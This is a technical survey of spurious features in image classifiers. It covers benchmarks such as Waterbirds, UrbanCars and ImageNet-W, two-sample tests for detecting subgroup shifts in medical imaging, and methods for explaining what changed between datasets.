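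To check that the tasks were fair, Santurkar and colleagues showed people images from two unnamed broad classes and asked them to sort images of unseen kinds into those classes. People did almost as well as on familiar kinds, while the accuracy of standard classifiers dropped by more than 30% in most cases. BREEDS is therefore a good test of whether a method detects a harmful shift, but it can't show whether the method identifies the right spurious feature, because it has no known spurious feature to check against.

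### Semi-synthetic data

To make semi-synthetic data, an experimenter inserts a feature into real photographs, choosing where it goes and how often it appears with each class. If a classifier then relies on that feature, the experimenter knows what a correct explanation must identify.

UrbanCars has two known spurious features, the background and a second object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted each car onto an urban or country scene and placed an urban object, such as a stop sign, or a country object, such as a cow, to its right. Sedans and hatchbacks count as urban cars, and trucks and vans as country cars. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers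 of images in all eight combinations of car, background and object type.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with standard training and measured 97.6% accuracy when they weighted the subgroups as in training. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower on images where only the background was unusual and 11.2 points lower where only the object was. Where both were unusual, it was 69.2 points lower, far more than the 26.5 points from adding the two separate drops. One helpful cue was usually enough to offset a misleading one, so testing one feature at a time would miss most of the drop in accuracy. Trying to reduce the classifier's reliance on one feature can also make it rely more on the other.

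*Spawrious* generates whole images. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw four dog breeds in six settings and a captioning model to discard pictures without a visible dog, which leaves 152,064 images. In the "one-to-one" version, each breed has its own background in most training images. For example, 97% of the bulldog images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other show a jungle, and the rest show a beach, which all breeds share. In the test set, every bulldog is on a mountain, a background that appeared mostly with dachshunds in training.

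In the "many-to-many" version, each pair of breeds appears with a pair of backgrounds. In the hardest variant, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches and in snow, and Labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts. The test images swap these backgrounds. In the 2023 experiments with a ResNet-50, *Spawrious* reports 58.7% accuracy on this variant with standard training and 68.9% with the best of six methods. The breeds are equally common, so class imbalance can't explain the errors. With four classes and six backgrounds, a confusion matrix can also reveal which background is responsible.

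A diagnostic method is right to report an inserted feature only if the classifier uses that feature. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, give the example of a model that receives coloured digits in greyscale and so can't use the colours. They also built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. A simple classifier on top of a pre-trained network identified the continent no better than chance. Such data are a useful control, because any report that the classifier relies on the continent is a false positive.

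A network's reliance on each spurious feature can also change during training, which changes the correct answer for an explanation method. On UrbanCars validation images, where the features are no longer correlated, the network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time after one pass through the training data and the second object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Anyone scoring an explanation method on UrbanCars should therefore measure reliance on each feature in the saved version of the network that the method explains.

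### The ImageNet watermark

Li and colleagues also found a spurious feature that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone who works there. Heatmaps for a ResNet-50 highlighted the watermark. None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, and the network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall.

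ImageNet-W, which is used to measure how much a classifier relies on watermarks, consists of the ImageNet validation images with a transparent watermark laid over each one. The table shows some of the results. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP is a vision-language model, trained on captioned images, that can classify an image by comparing it with the class names.

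| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Change with watermark | Change on cartons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| Larger vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), no training on ImageNet | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| SWAG (ViT-H/14), pre-trained on 3.6 billion images | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
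| Average of all models tested | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The overall drop, to 49.4% for the ResNet-50, probably overstates how much the models associate the watermark with cartons. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the loss may come from unfamiliar writing covering the object. The gain on cartons is better evidence, since covering an object should not make it easier to recognise. By that measure, the ViT-B/32 depends on the watermark nearly as much as the ResNet-50 does, although its overall drop is only a third as large. However, ImageNet has just 50 validation images of cartons, so CLIP's 12-point gain amounts to six images.

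### Scores in 2026

Methods that use subgroup labels have left little room for improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two most popular datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA for Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method for minimising the loss of the worst subgroup. *Spawrious* (2023) had already quoted 90.5% for Group DRO on Waterbirds. *SAGE* (2026) still tests its method on both datasets, along with MetaShift.

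Waterbirds becomes much harder without the 240 minority images in its training set. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, retraining only the last layer of a network gave 90.7% worst-group accuracy with those images and 15.1% without them. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, were the first, to their knowledge, to pass 90% worst-group accuracy in this setting. They paste each bird onto many random backgrounds and average a vision-language model's embeddings of these images, which mostly cancels out the backgrounds. They then train the model to give the bird that average embedding on any background, and fit a simple classifier to the Waterbirds training images.

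| Method, using CLIP | Worst-group accuracy with minority images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on the original model | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Same pasted images, ordinary training on class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Method of Zaazou and Thomas | 92.1% | 91.8% |

With SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model, the method reached 92.7% with no minority images in the data for the final classifier. However, the earlier step pastes birds from the source collection of Waterbirds onto random scenes, so the model is still trained on images of waterbirds on land. The middle row shows that this exposure accounts for about 47 of the 67 points gained, and the new training objective for the other 20. The method also requires someone to suspect the background beforehand and to cut out the objects, although using as few as 50 cut-out birds gives a result within 3% of the full one. Zaazou and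 Thomas note that the method would not work on CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the face.

### Larger models are not reliably better

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tests whether larger pre-trained models depend less on spurious features. It covers 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, each used without further training. The first two rows below give rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row comes from 26 comparisons between models that differ only in size.

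| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average effect of a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 | −4.2 |

On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 of those comparisons and the smaller in 13, so the average loss of 4.2 points does not mean that larger models are generally worse. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The model that reached 86.4% had the best UrbanCars result of those the paper singles out, and it reached 89.2% on CelebA.

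On UrbanCars, model size correlated more strongly with accuracy when the background and object both matched the car (0.52) than when neither did (0.16). Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

The paper also attributes gains of up to 25 points to careful selection of training data, but its results are mixed. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, as did models trained on an unfiltered dataset of the same size. The wording of the class descriptions also affects the results. With a different set of prompts, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Because none of the models trained on UrbanCars, the study measures associations they had picked up from web data, not how easily a large model would learn a new spurious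 feature during training.

### Natural examples from visual question answering

All the datasets so far require someone to pick the attribute first, whereas SpuriVerse starts from model errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious features, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these cases, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature present. In one example, a model mistakes a person walking with ski poles for a skier.

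The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the 124 original questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The test is harsh because it includes only questions that a strong model had answered incorrectly. On the generated images, which are a fairer test, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (December 2025) reported a score of 37.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The score rose to 53.8% when a separate language model did the reasoning and could only ask the vision model simple factual questions. Because more than 60% of the correct answers were option B, they shuffled the options before testing. These scores all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

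### Limits of the benchmarks

Waterbirds and CelebA each have only one spurious attribute, with two values. Ten such attributes and two classes would make 2,048 subgroups, many with few or no images. A method that searches for subgroups on which the classifier performs poorly can therefore succeed on Waterbirds but fail on a hospital's records, which may contain too many subgroups to search. Researchers who test a method on Waterbirds also know that the spurious feature is the background, so they can stop adjusting the method once it finds the background.

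Researchers also have the advantage of validation data with subgroup labels. Li et al. and Bell et al. both used these labels to choose training settings by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that don't use them in training. A user who hasn't identified the spurious attribute has no such labels. *Spawrious* avoids relying on them by choosing settings on held-out images from the training environments.

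The datasets also disagree about which methods are best. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of objects in varied contexts. To see why, they measured how much of each dataset's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model normally and another with every subgroup weighted equally, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst test subgroup:

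$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{standard model})}.$$

$K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift's indoor/outdoor cats and dogs, and −0.47 for NICO++. Reliance on context explains little of the difficulty in the last two datasets, so a method that finds no strong spurious feature there may be correct. CelebA's high value warrants some caution because weighting the subgroups equally also corrects the shortage of blond people.

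Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the method that does best on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of their own data. Computing $K$ requires subgroup labels, but practitioners without them can add an artificial mark to a copy of their training images, mostly in one class, and retrain the classifier. If the retrained classifier's accuracy depends on the mark, a diagnostic method worth using on the original data should be able to find the mark.

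## Testing whether the subgroup mix has changed

An engineer who suspects a subgroup shift usually has two collections of images, one from validation and one from deployment, and no subgroup labels for the deployment images. A two-sample test checks whether both collections could have come from the same distribution. It reduces the difference between them to one number, the test statistic, and compares it with the values chance alone would produce.

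### Why outlier detection misses the change

An outlier detector scores images one at a time and flags those unlike the training data. It misses a subgroup shift because each new image still resembles some of the training images. For example, the Waterbirds training set contains 184 landbirds on water, so the detector would not flag another such photograph, even if half the landbirds in the new data were on water.

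Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, demonstrated this with ODIN, a widely used detector that flags an image when the classifier has little confidence in its top class. They used the handwritten digits of MNIST and made the new data consist entirely of 5s. One classifier had trained on all ten digits and another on every digit except 5. They set the threshold so that ODIN flagged 5% of images from the original data. It flagged 80% of the 5s for the classifier that had never seen one, but only 4% for the classifier trained on all ten digits. A team monitoring the latter would therefore have seen the alarm rate fall slightly when the data changed from all ten digits to only 5s.

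Outliers and shifts also call for different responses. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) point out in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that engineers can distrust the prediction for one outlier and keep using the model, whereas a shift in the whole population may mean retraining or withdrawing it.

### Three two-sample tests

Images have too many dimensions for most classical tests. A colour image 512 pixels square contains nearly 800,000 numbers, and *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of shift tests, warns that standard kernel tests lose power (the chance of detecting a real shift) as the number of dimensions grows. The three tests that Koch and colleagues compared in 2023 therefore use a neural network to extract a few informative numbers from each image. Below, $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are test images from the old dataset and $y_1, \dots, y_m$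 are test images from the new one.

For the *domain classifier test* (C2ST in papers), the engineer sets aside part of each dataset and trains a network on it to tell old images from new ones. The statistic is the difference between the network's average outputs $f$ on the remaining images:

$$t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i f(y_i).$$

If the datasets don't differ, the network can't learn anything that generalizes to the test images, and $t$ stays near zero. After a subgroup shift, every kind of image still occurs in both datasets, so the network will misjudge many individual images, but the averages for the two datasets can still differ.

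A permutation test checks whether $t$ is larger than chance would likely produce. The engineer pools the test images, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes $t$. With 999 repeats, for example, the difference is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 50 of the new values are at least as large as the original $t$. Related images must stay together in the shuffle, or false alarms become more frequent. For this reason, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) shuffled whole mammography exams of four images each.

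The *kernel test* uses a function $k$ that is high for similar images and low for dissimilar ones. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares similarity within each dataset with similarity between them:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \bar{k}_{old,old} + \bar{k}_{new,new} - 2\,\bar{k}_{old,new}.$$

Here $\bar{k}_{old,old}$ is the average similarity between two different old images, $\bar{k}_{new,new}$ is the same for new images, and $\bar{k}_{old,new}$ is the average similarity between an old image and a new one. Without a shift, the statistic is zero on average. In the deep-kernel version, $k$ combines a comparison of the raw images with a comparison of 128 features from a network. The engineer trains this network to make the MMD between the two training parts as large as possible. The threshold again comes from a permutation test. Averaging over pairs of images takes a lot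 of memory, so Koch and colleagues had to shrink their retinal images from 512 to 96 pixels a side.

For a pure subgroup shift, the MMD depends on the change in shares in a simple way. If a population consists of subgroups A and B, and B's share rises from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P_{old}, P_{new}) = (\beta - \alpha)^2\,\text{MMD}^2(A, B).$$

An increase in a subgroup's share of the data from 5% to 15% produces only 1% of the squared discrepancy between the subgroups themselves, while an increase from 50% to 100% produces 25%.

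The *output test* requires no new network, because it uses the probabilities that the monitored classifier already produces. For each class $c$, let $F_{X,c}(p)$ be the share of old images to which the classifier gives that class a probability of at most $p$, and let $F_{Y,c}(p)$ be the same for new images. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$t_c = \max_p \left|F_{X,c}(p) - F_{Y,c}(p)\right|.$$

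A standard formula converts $t_c$ into a p-value. Testing $C$ classes gives $C$ chances of a false alarm, so the engineer applies the Bonferroni correction and reports a shift only if some class has a p-value of at most $0.05/C$. For five grades of eye disease, the limit is 0.01. This test can detect only changes that affect the classifier's outputs. If a classifier ignored backgrounds, moving every bird onto water would not change the statistic.

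| Test | Data for training | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | Unlabelled images from both datasets | Permutation test |
| Deep-kernel MMD | Unlabelled images from both datasets | Permutation test |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on outputs | Labelled old images, for the monitored classifier itself | Standard formula, with Bonferroni correction |

None of the tests requires class labels for the new images.

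### Which shifts the tests detected

Koch and colleagues (2023) drew between 10 and 500 test images from each dataset and repeated every test 100 times. They first used the partly covered digits described earlier, raising the share of covered digits from half to all. The domain classifier and the kernel test both detected this shift reliably with 100 or more images, and the domain classifier performed clearly better. The output test still had low power at 500 images, even though the shift lowered the digit classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 91.9%.

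The second dataset, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from five hospitals. The accuracy of a tumour classifier trained on all five ranged from 75.9% to 92.6% across the hospitals. When the new data came from a single hospital, the domain classifier detected the shift very reliably, and the kernel test did well with about 50 or more images. The output test had lower power, which varied by hospital.

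The last dataset contains about 130,000 retinal photographs from screening for diabetic eye disease. The table shows how often the tests detected a shift when the new data contained only the subgroup named. The disease classifier's accuracy on all test images was 86.8%.

| New data | Share in old data | Accuracy | Domain classifier, 100 images | 500 images | Kernel test, 100 images | 500 images |
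|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality images | 40% | 84.5% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 94% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 10% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Women | 60% | 87.9% | 78% | 100% | 6% | 18% |

The output test did well only on shifts involving patients with other eye diseases, presumably because those diseases change the predicted grade. With 100 images, it detected 24% of shifts involving lower-quality images.

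The domain classifier needed a lot of training data to detect subtle differences. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) varied the number of training images in a follow-up study, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, and kept 500 for testing. For lower image quality and for other eye diseases, 500 training images from each dataset were enough to detect every shift. For patients' sex, which human experts can't see in a retinal photograph, the test detected 79% of shifts with 30,000 training images and did no better than chance with 1,000.

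All three tests detected a shift to a single ethnic group more easily when that group was rare in the old data. Koch and colleagues suggest that this is because a rare group resembles an outlier. A simpler explanation is that a shift to a rare group is a larger change. White patients went from 11% to 100% of the data, while Latin American patients went from 69% to 100%.

These results reverse the ranking in *Failing Loudly*, which, according to Dombrowski and colleagues, found the output test the most sensitive on digits and small photographs. The results may differ because that paper's simulated shifts included changes in class proportions, which directly affect a classifier's outputs.

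### How many images a test needs

In most of these experiments, one subgroup replaced the entire population. Smaller changes require far more images. Suppose a minority subgroup's share rises from 5% to 15%, and some score, such as a domain classifier's output, averages 0 for other images and 2 for the subgroup, with noise of standard deviation 1 in both. The average score rises from 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. The variance at share $p$ is $1 + 4p(1-p)$, which gives 1.19 before and 1.51 after. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of images from each dataset is

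$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1.19 + 1.51)}{(0.3 - 0.1)^2} \approx 530.$$

The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Change in share | Separation of the subgroup | Images from each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 2 standard deviations | 2,000 |
| 5% to 15% | 1 standard deviation | 1,700 |
| 5% to 15% | 2 standard deviations | 530 |
| 5% to 15% | Perfect (subgroup labels known) | 140 |
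| 5% to 50% | 2 standard deviations | 31 |
| 5% to 100% | 2 standard deviations | 5 |

The row from 5% to 50% matches the change in minority share between the Waterbirds training and test sets. Recording the attribute reduces the number of images needed by almost three quarters in the 5% to 15% case, so a hospital that can log the scanner or the patient's age should do so. A very large old dataset would also cut the number of new images from 530 to about 250. All these figures are for testing alone and assume that a good score already exists. Learning a score takes more images, as the example of patients' sex shows.

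### Separating prevalence from appearance

A detected shift may come from a change in how common a disease is or from a change in how the images look. The difference matters for repair. If only the prevalence has changed, adjusting the model's output probabilities may be enough, but the same adjustment can make matters worse if the cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues separate the two in four steps:

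1. Run the output test, and run a kernel test on features from a self-supervised network, one trained without class labels. Apply the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values together.
2. If there is a shift, estimate the disease prevalence in the new data from the model's outputs, and resample the old data to match it.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, attribute the shift to prevalence.
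4. If a difference remains, the appearance has changed. Repeat the output test as well. If the outputs differed before resampling but no longer do, conclude that both prevalence and appearance have changed, and otherwise that only appearance has.

A simple version of step 2 estimates prevalence without labels. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in the old data, and now flags 24% of all patients. The new prevalence $\pi$ then satisfies $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.24$, so it is 20%. Roschewitz and colleagues use a more refined estimator, but it also assumes that neither ill nor healthy patients' images have changed in appearance. Their paper defines prevalence shift by an unchanged $P(y \mid x)$, but the resampling step requires an unchanged $P(x \mid y)$, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' definition. A scanner that caused more false positives could also raise the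 share of flagged patients to 24%. The feature comparison might still reveal the change in appearance, but step 4 could then wrongly report a change in prevalence as well.

The method combines two tests because each misses changes that the other detects. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women, whereas the feature test using self-supervised networks detected 85% on average with 250 images. However, the feature test detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence. The choice of network also mattered, but a self-supervised network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better.

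Across chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified 89% of changes in scanner or image source with 500 images, or 250 exams for mammograms. It did worse when both kinds of shift occurred together, correctly identifying 85% with 1,000 images.

An "appearance" result doesn't show whether the subgroup mix has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues put a change in the patient population and a change of scanner in the same category, and acknowledge that their method can't tell them apart. In Waterbirds, a higher proportion of waterbirds would count as a prevalence shift. More landbirds on water, a pure subgroup shift, would count as a change in appearance, but so would the blurring camera mentioned earlier, which causes no subgroup shift. Records of patients and equipment,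 where they exist, can help to determine whether the population or the scanner changed.

### Monitoring tools in 2026

Engineers can run such tests with open-source software. In November 2026, Almansour and Tonguz compared three packages in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. Alibi-Detect and NannyML compare a window of recent images with reference data, while PyTorch-OOD scores single images. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and applied them to two others. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other.

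With windows of 16, 32 or 64 images, detection generally improved as the window grew, but the methods differed widely. On the collection with the larger drop, one method in Alibi-Detect, the Cramér–von Mises test, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images, whereas NannyML's Hellinger distance detected few shifts in small windows. The same method could also behave differently with another classifier or another target collection. The single-image detectors took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image but separated old from new images only moderately, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.77. (The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random new image as more unusual than a random old one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

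These shifts changed the geography and the cameras together, which makes them much easier to detect than a change in subgroup mix. In the 5% to 15% example, a test with 64 images from each dataset has a power of about 16%, and unlimited old images would raise it only to about 33%. A short window therefore suits sudden, wholesale changes, and an engineer monitoring the subgroup mix has to collect images for longer. Almansour and Tonguz measured how often the window methods flagged shifted data, which doesn't show how often they would flag unshifted data. False alarms add up in continuous monitoring. A team that runs one independent test a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

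### What a positive test leaves open

A significant result doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen, and the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it harms performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) applied a tumour classifier to Camelyon17, with three hospitals as the reference and two others, which used different scanners, as new data. By two measures of shift, including the MMD, both new hospitals differed from the reference about 25 times as much as random samples of the reference did. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital but rose slightly at the other, even though the second was about twice as far from the reference as the first by another distance measure.

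The answer can also depend on the measure of performance. In the 2024 retinal study, Koch and colleagues found that the model was less accurate for patients with other eye diseases than for those without (84% compared with 87%), but detected a larger share of the cases that needed referral (82% compared with 58%). A shift towards patients with other eye diseases would therefore lower accuracy but raise the share of these cases detected.

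Guan and Zhou also propose monitoring the model's confidence, because its predictions clustered around 50% at the hospital where it failed. Dombrowski and colleagues are more sceptical, citing earlier experiments in which models made confident but wrong predictions on classes absent from their training data. Their caution seems especially relevant to spurious features, because a classifier that relies on the background may label a woodpecker over a lake as a waterbird with high confidence.

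If some of the new images are labelled, a more direct check is possible. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends a two-sample test applied jointly to the features and the correctness of each prediction, which can detect a loss of accuracy confined to one part of the population. According to the paper, detecting a gradual loss within a patient subgroup from limited data is still an open problem. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any large enough subgroup has lost an unacceptable amount of performance, and then which variables might explain the loss.

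A significant result also does not identify the subgroup that grew. For driving scenarios, *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) follows a moderately successful domain classifier with a local test, which examines each scenario's nearest neighbours to find where the datasets differ. An option that takes less work, which Dombrowski and colleagues attribute to *Failing Loudly*, is to label only the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new dataset and check the monitored model's accuracy on them. After a subgroup shift, many of these images should come from subgroups that have grown, so looking through them may suggest what they have in common. Tests run on explanations of the model's predictions may also suggest this.

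## Explaining what has changed between two datasets

A two-sample test can show that new images differ from old ones, but an engineer who has to act on the result needs to know how they differ, for example that more landbirds now appear on water. There are three main ways to find out: compare explanations of the model's predictions, the frequency of named concepts, or written descriptions of the images' content. Two further methods can be used to find the subgroups whose predictions or accuracy changed. Some of these methods give results about the model and others only about the data.

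| Method | What it compares | Class labels for new data? | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | Feature attributions | No | The model's use of the data |
| Concept tests | Predicted concepts | No | The data |
| VisDiff | Captions and images | No | The data, unless the model's errors define the two sets |
| Group-aware mapping | Word counts from captions | No, but group labels | The data |
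| ShapShift | Average predictions | No | The model's predictions |
| SHIFT | Accuracy | Yes | The model's accuracy |

### Comparing explanations

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, apply the domain classifier test to attributions instead of inputs:

1. Compute an attribution for every feature of every example in a held-out set of old data.
2. Do the same for the new data, using the same model.
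3. Train a second classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell old attributions from new ones, and measure its AUC on examples it has not seen. An AUC near 0.5 means that it found no difference.
4. Inspect the second classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions changed.

The attributions are Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which one could reveal the features to the model. The values for one example add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, and a feature that never affects the prediction gets zero. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the version that treats features as independent gives

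$$S_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average in the old data.

In the model $f = 2x_1 + 0x_2$, the attribution of $x_2$ is always zero. If the average of $x_2$ rises by 5, a test on the inputs will detect a shift, but the attributions will stay the same. If the average of $x_1$ rises by 0.5, its average attribution rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1. The reference average $\bar{x}_1$ has to come from the old data both before and after the shift, because recomputing it on the new data would cancel the change in attribution.

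Attributions can also reveal changes that don't show up in the predictions. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$. In the old data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both datasets, so the output test detects no change. But the average attribution of $x_1$ rises by 1, and that of $x_2$ falls by 1.

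If a model multiplies two features, a change in their correlation changes the attributions. Mougan and colleagues fitted boosted decision trees to the product of two independent features, then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. Testing each feature separately on 50,000 samples gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the same test on each feature's attributions gave values below $10^{-147}$. For an exact product of features with mean zero, each attribution is $x_1x_2/2$, and its average rises from 0 to 0.1.

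For the two-feature bird classifier described earlier, with weight 2 on the background and 1 on the bird, the method would correctly identify the background as the source of the subgroup shift between the Waterbirds training and test sets. The share of images on water rises from 26% in the training set to 50% in the test set, and the share of waterbirds falls from 23% to 22%. In that model, the background signal averages 2 on water and −2 on land, and the bird signal averages 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The background's average attribution would therefore rise by 2 × 4 × 0.241 = 1.9, and the bird's would fall by 1 × 2 × 0.011 = 0.02.

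A logistic regression could still miss a similar shift in a balanced dataset. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and half the images show water, both before and after the shift, but the background matches the bird in 95% of old images and 50% of new ones. The bird and background attributions would each keep the same distribution, and only how often they have opposite signs would change. A logistic regression on these two attributions would have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Detecting this shift requires a second classifier that can model interactions between features, such as boosted trees.

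### How well explanation shift works

Mougan and colleagues measured how strongly each test's statistic correlated with the size of a simulated shift. When they varied the relationship between two features, this correlation was 0.99 for attributions, 0.97 for a distance between predictions and 0.18 for a domain classifier on the inputs. In another experiment, they trained an income classifier on census records of white people, then added a growing share of people from a group absent from training. Attributions scored 0.98, but a simple test on the inputs scored 0.99. So attributions are not always more sensitive, and their main advantage is that they connect the change to the model. These scores also measure how steadily a statistic rises with the shift, not how often a test would detect it.

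For a model trained on Californian data from 2014, the attributions differed most in Puerto Rico and least in California four years later. Place of birth contributed most to the difference in Puerto Rico, which is plausible. The result also depends on the model, since decision trees with only one or two levels of splits showed no explanation shift when a new group appeared, while more complex models did.

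Explanation shift can't predict a loss of accuracy or detect a change in how labels depend on inputs. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease, the same X-rays produce the same predictions and attributions, even though some of the correct answers have changed. Finding such a change requires labels for some of the new data. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) proposes a method for tabular data that traces the resulting loss of performance to a small set of features.

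### What replaces the columns of a table

Mougan and colleagues tested their method only on tabular data and left its use on images as an open question. A column such as "age" has the same meaning in every row of a table, but the pixel at the centre of a photograph may show a wing in one image and a lake in the next. Comparing attributions pixel by pixel would therefore mostly measure where objects are in the images.

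An engineer needs columns that mean the same thing in every image. If masks are available, the engineer can add up the attributions inside the bird and those outside it to get two columns, "bird" and "background". A positive background score would mean that the scene pushed the classifier towards "waterbird", so the sign distinguishes water from land even though both share a column. New images rarely come with masks, so a segmentation model would have to draw them, and its errors could look like a shift. Masks also don't help with a feature such as sex in CelebA, which has no region of its own.

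The coordinates of the network's embedding can also be used as columns. They exist for every image but have no names, so a test can detect a change without being able to explain it. Concepts have names and don't require a location, but someone has to define them or find them in the network.

### Comparing concepts

A concept bottleneck model classifies images in two stages. The first predicts a list of concepts that people can name, such as "webbed feet" or "water in the background", and the second computes the class from those predictions alone. Training the first stage requires images labeled for every concept.

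Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, use the first stage to explain a shift. They run it on both datasets and carry out a separate two-sample test for each concept, with a Bonferroni correction when testing the predicted probabilities. If at least one concept differs significantly, they report a shift, and they rank the concepts by a concept shift score. With $k$ concepts and test statistics $t_1, \dots, t_k$, the score of concept $i$ is

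$$\text{CSS}_i = \frac{t_i}{t_1 + \dots + t_k}.$$

If a model always predicts correctly whether a concept is present, the concept's Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the change in the share of images that contain it. Between the Waterbirds training and test sets, the statistic would be 0.241 for "water background" and 0.011 for "waterbird", giving the background a score of 0.96 and the bird 0.04. The scores always add up to 1, even when the only differences are due to chance, so the ranking is meaningful only if a test has found a significant difference between the datasets.

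Wijaya and colleagues tried this on two sets of computer-generated shapes. In dSprites, the task was to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, and the concepts included shape, size, rotation and position. When they changed the sizes of the shapes, an output test on the predicted classes did not detect the change with up to 10,000 images. The version using predicted probabilities detected it only in some cases, with many images. This is unsurprising, because classifying shapes doesn't require information about their size. The concept tests detected the change and ranked size first. When they moved the shapes, the tests ranked horizontal and vertical position first.

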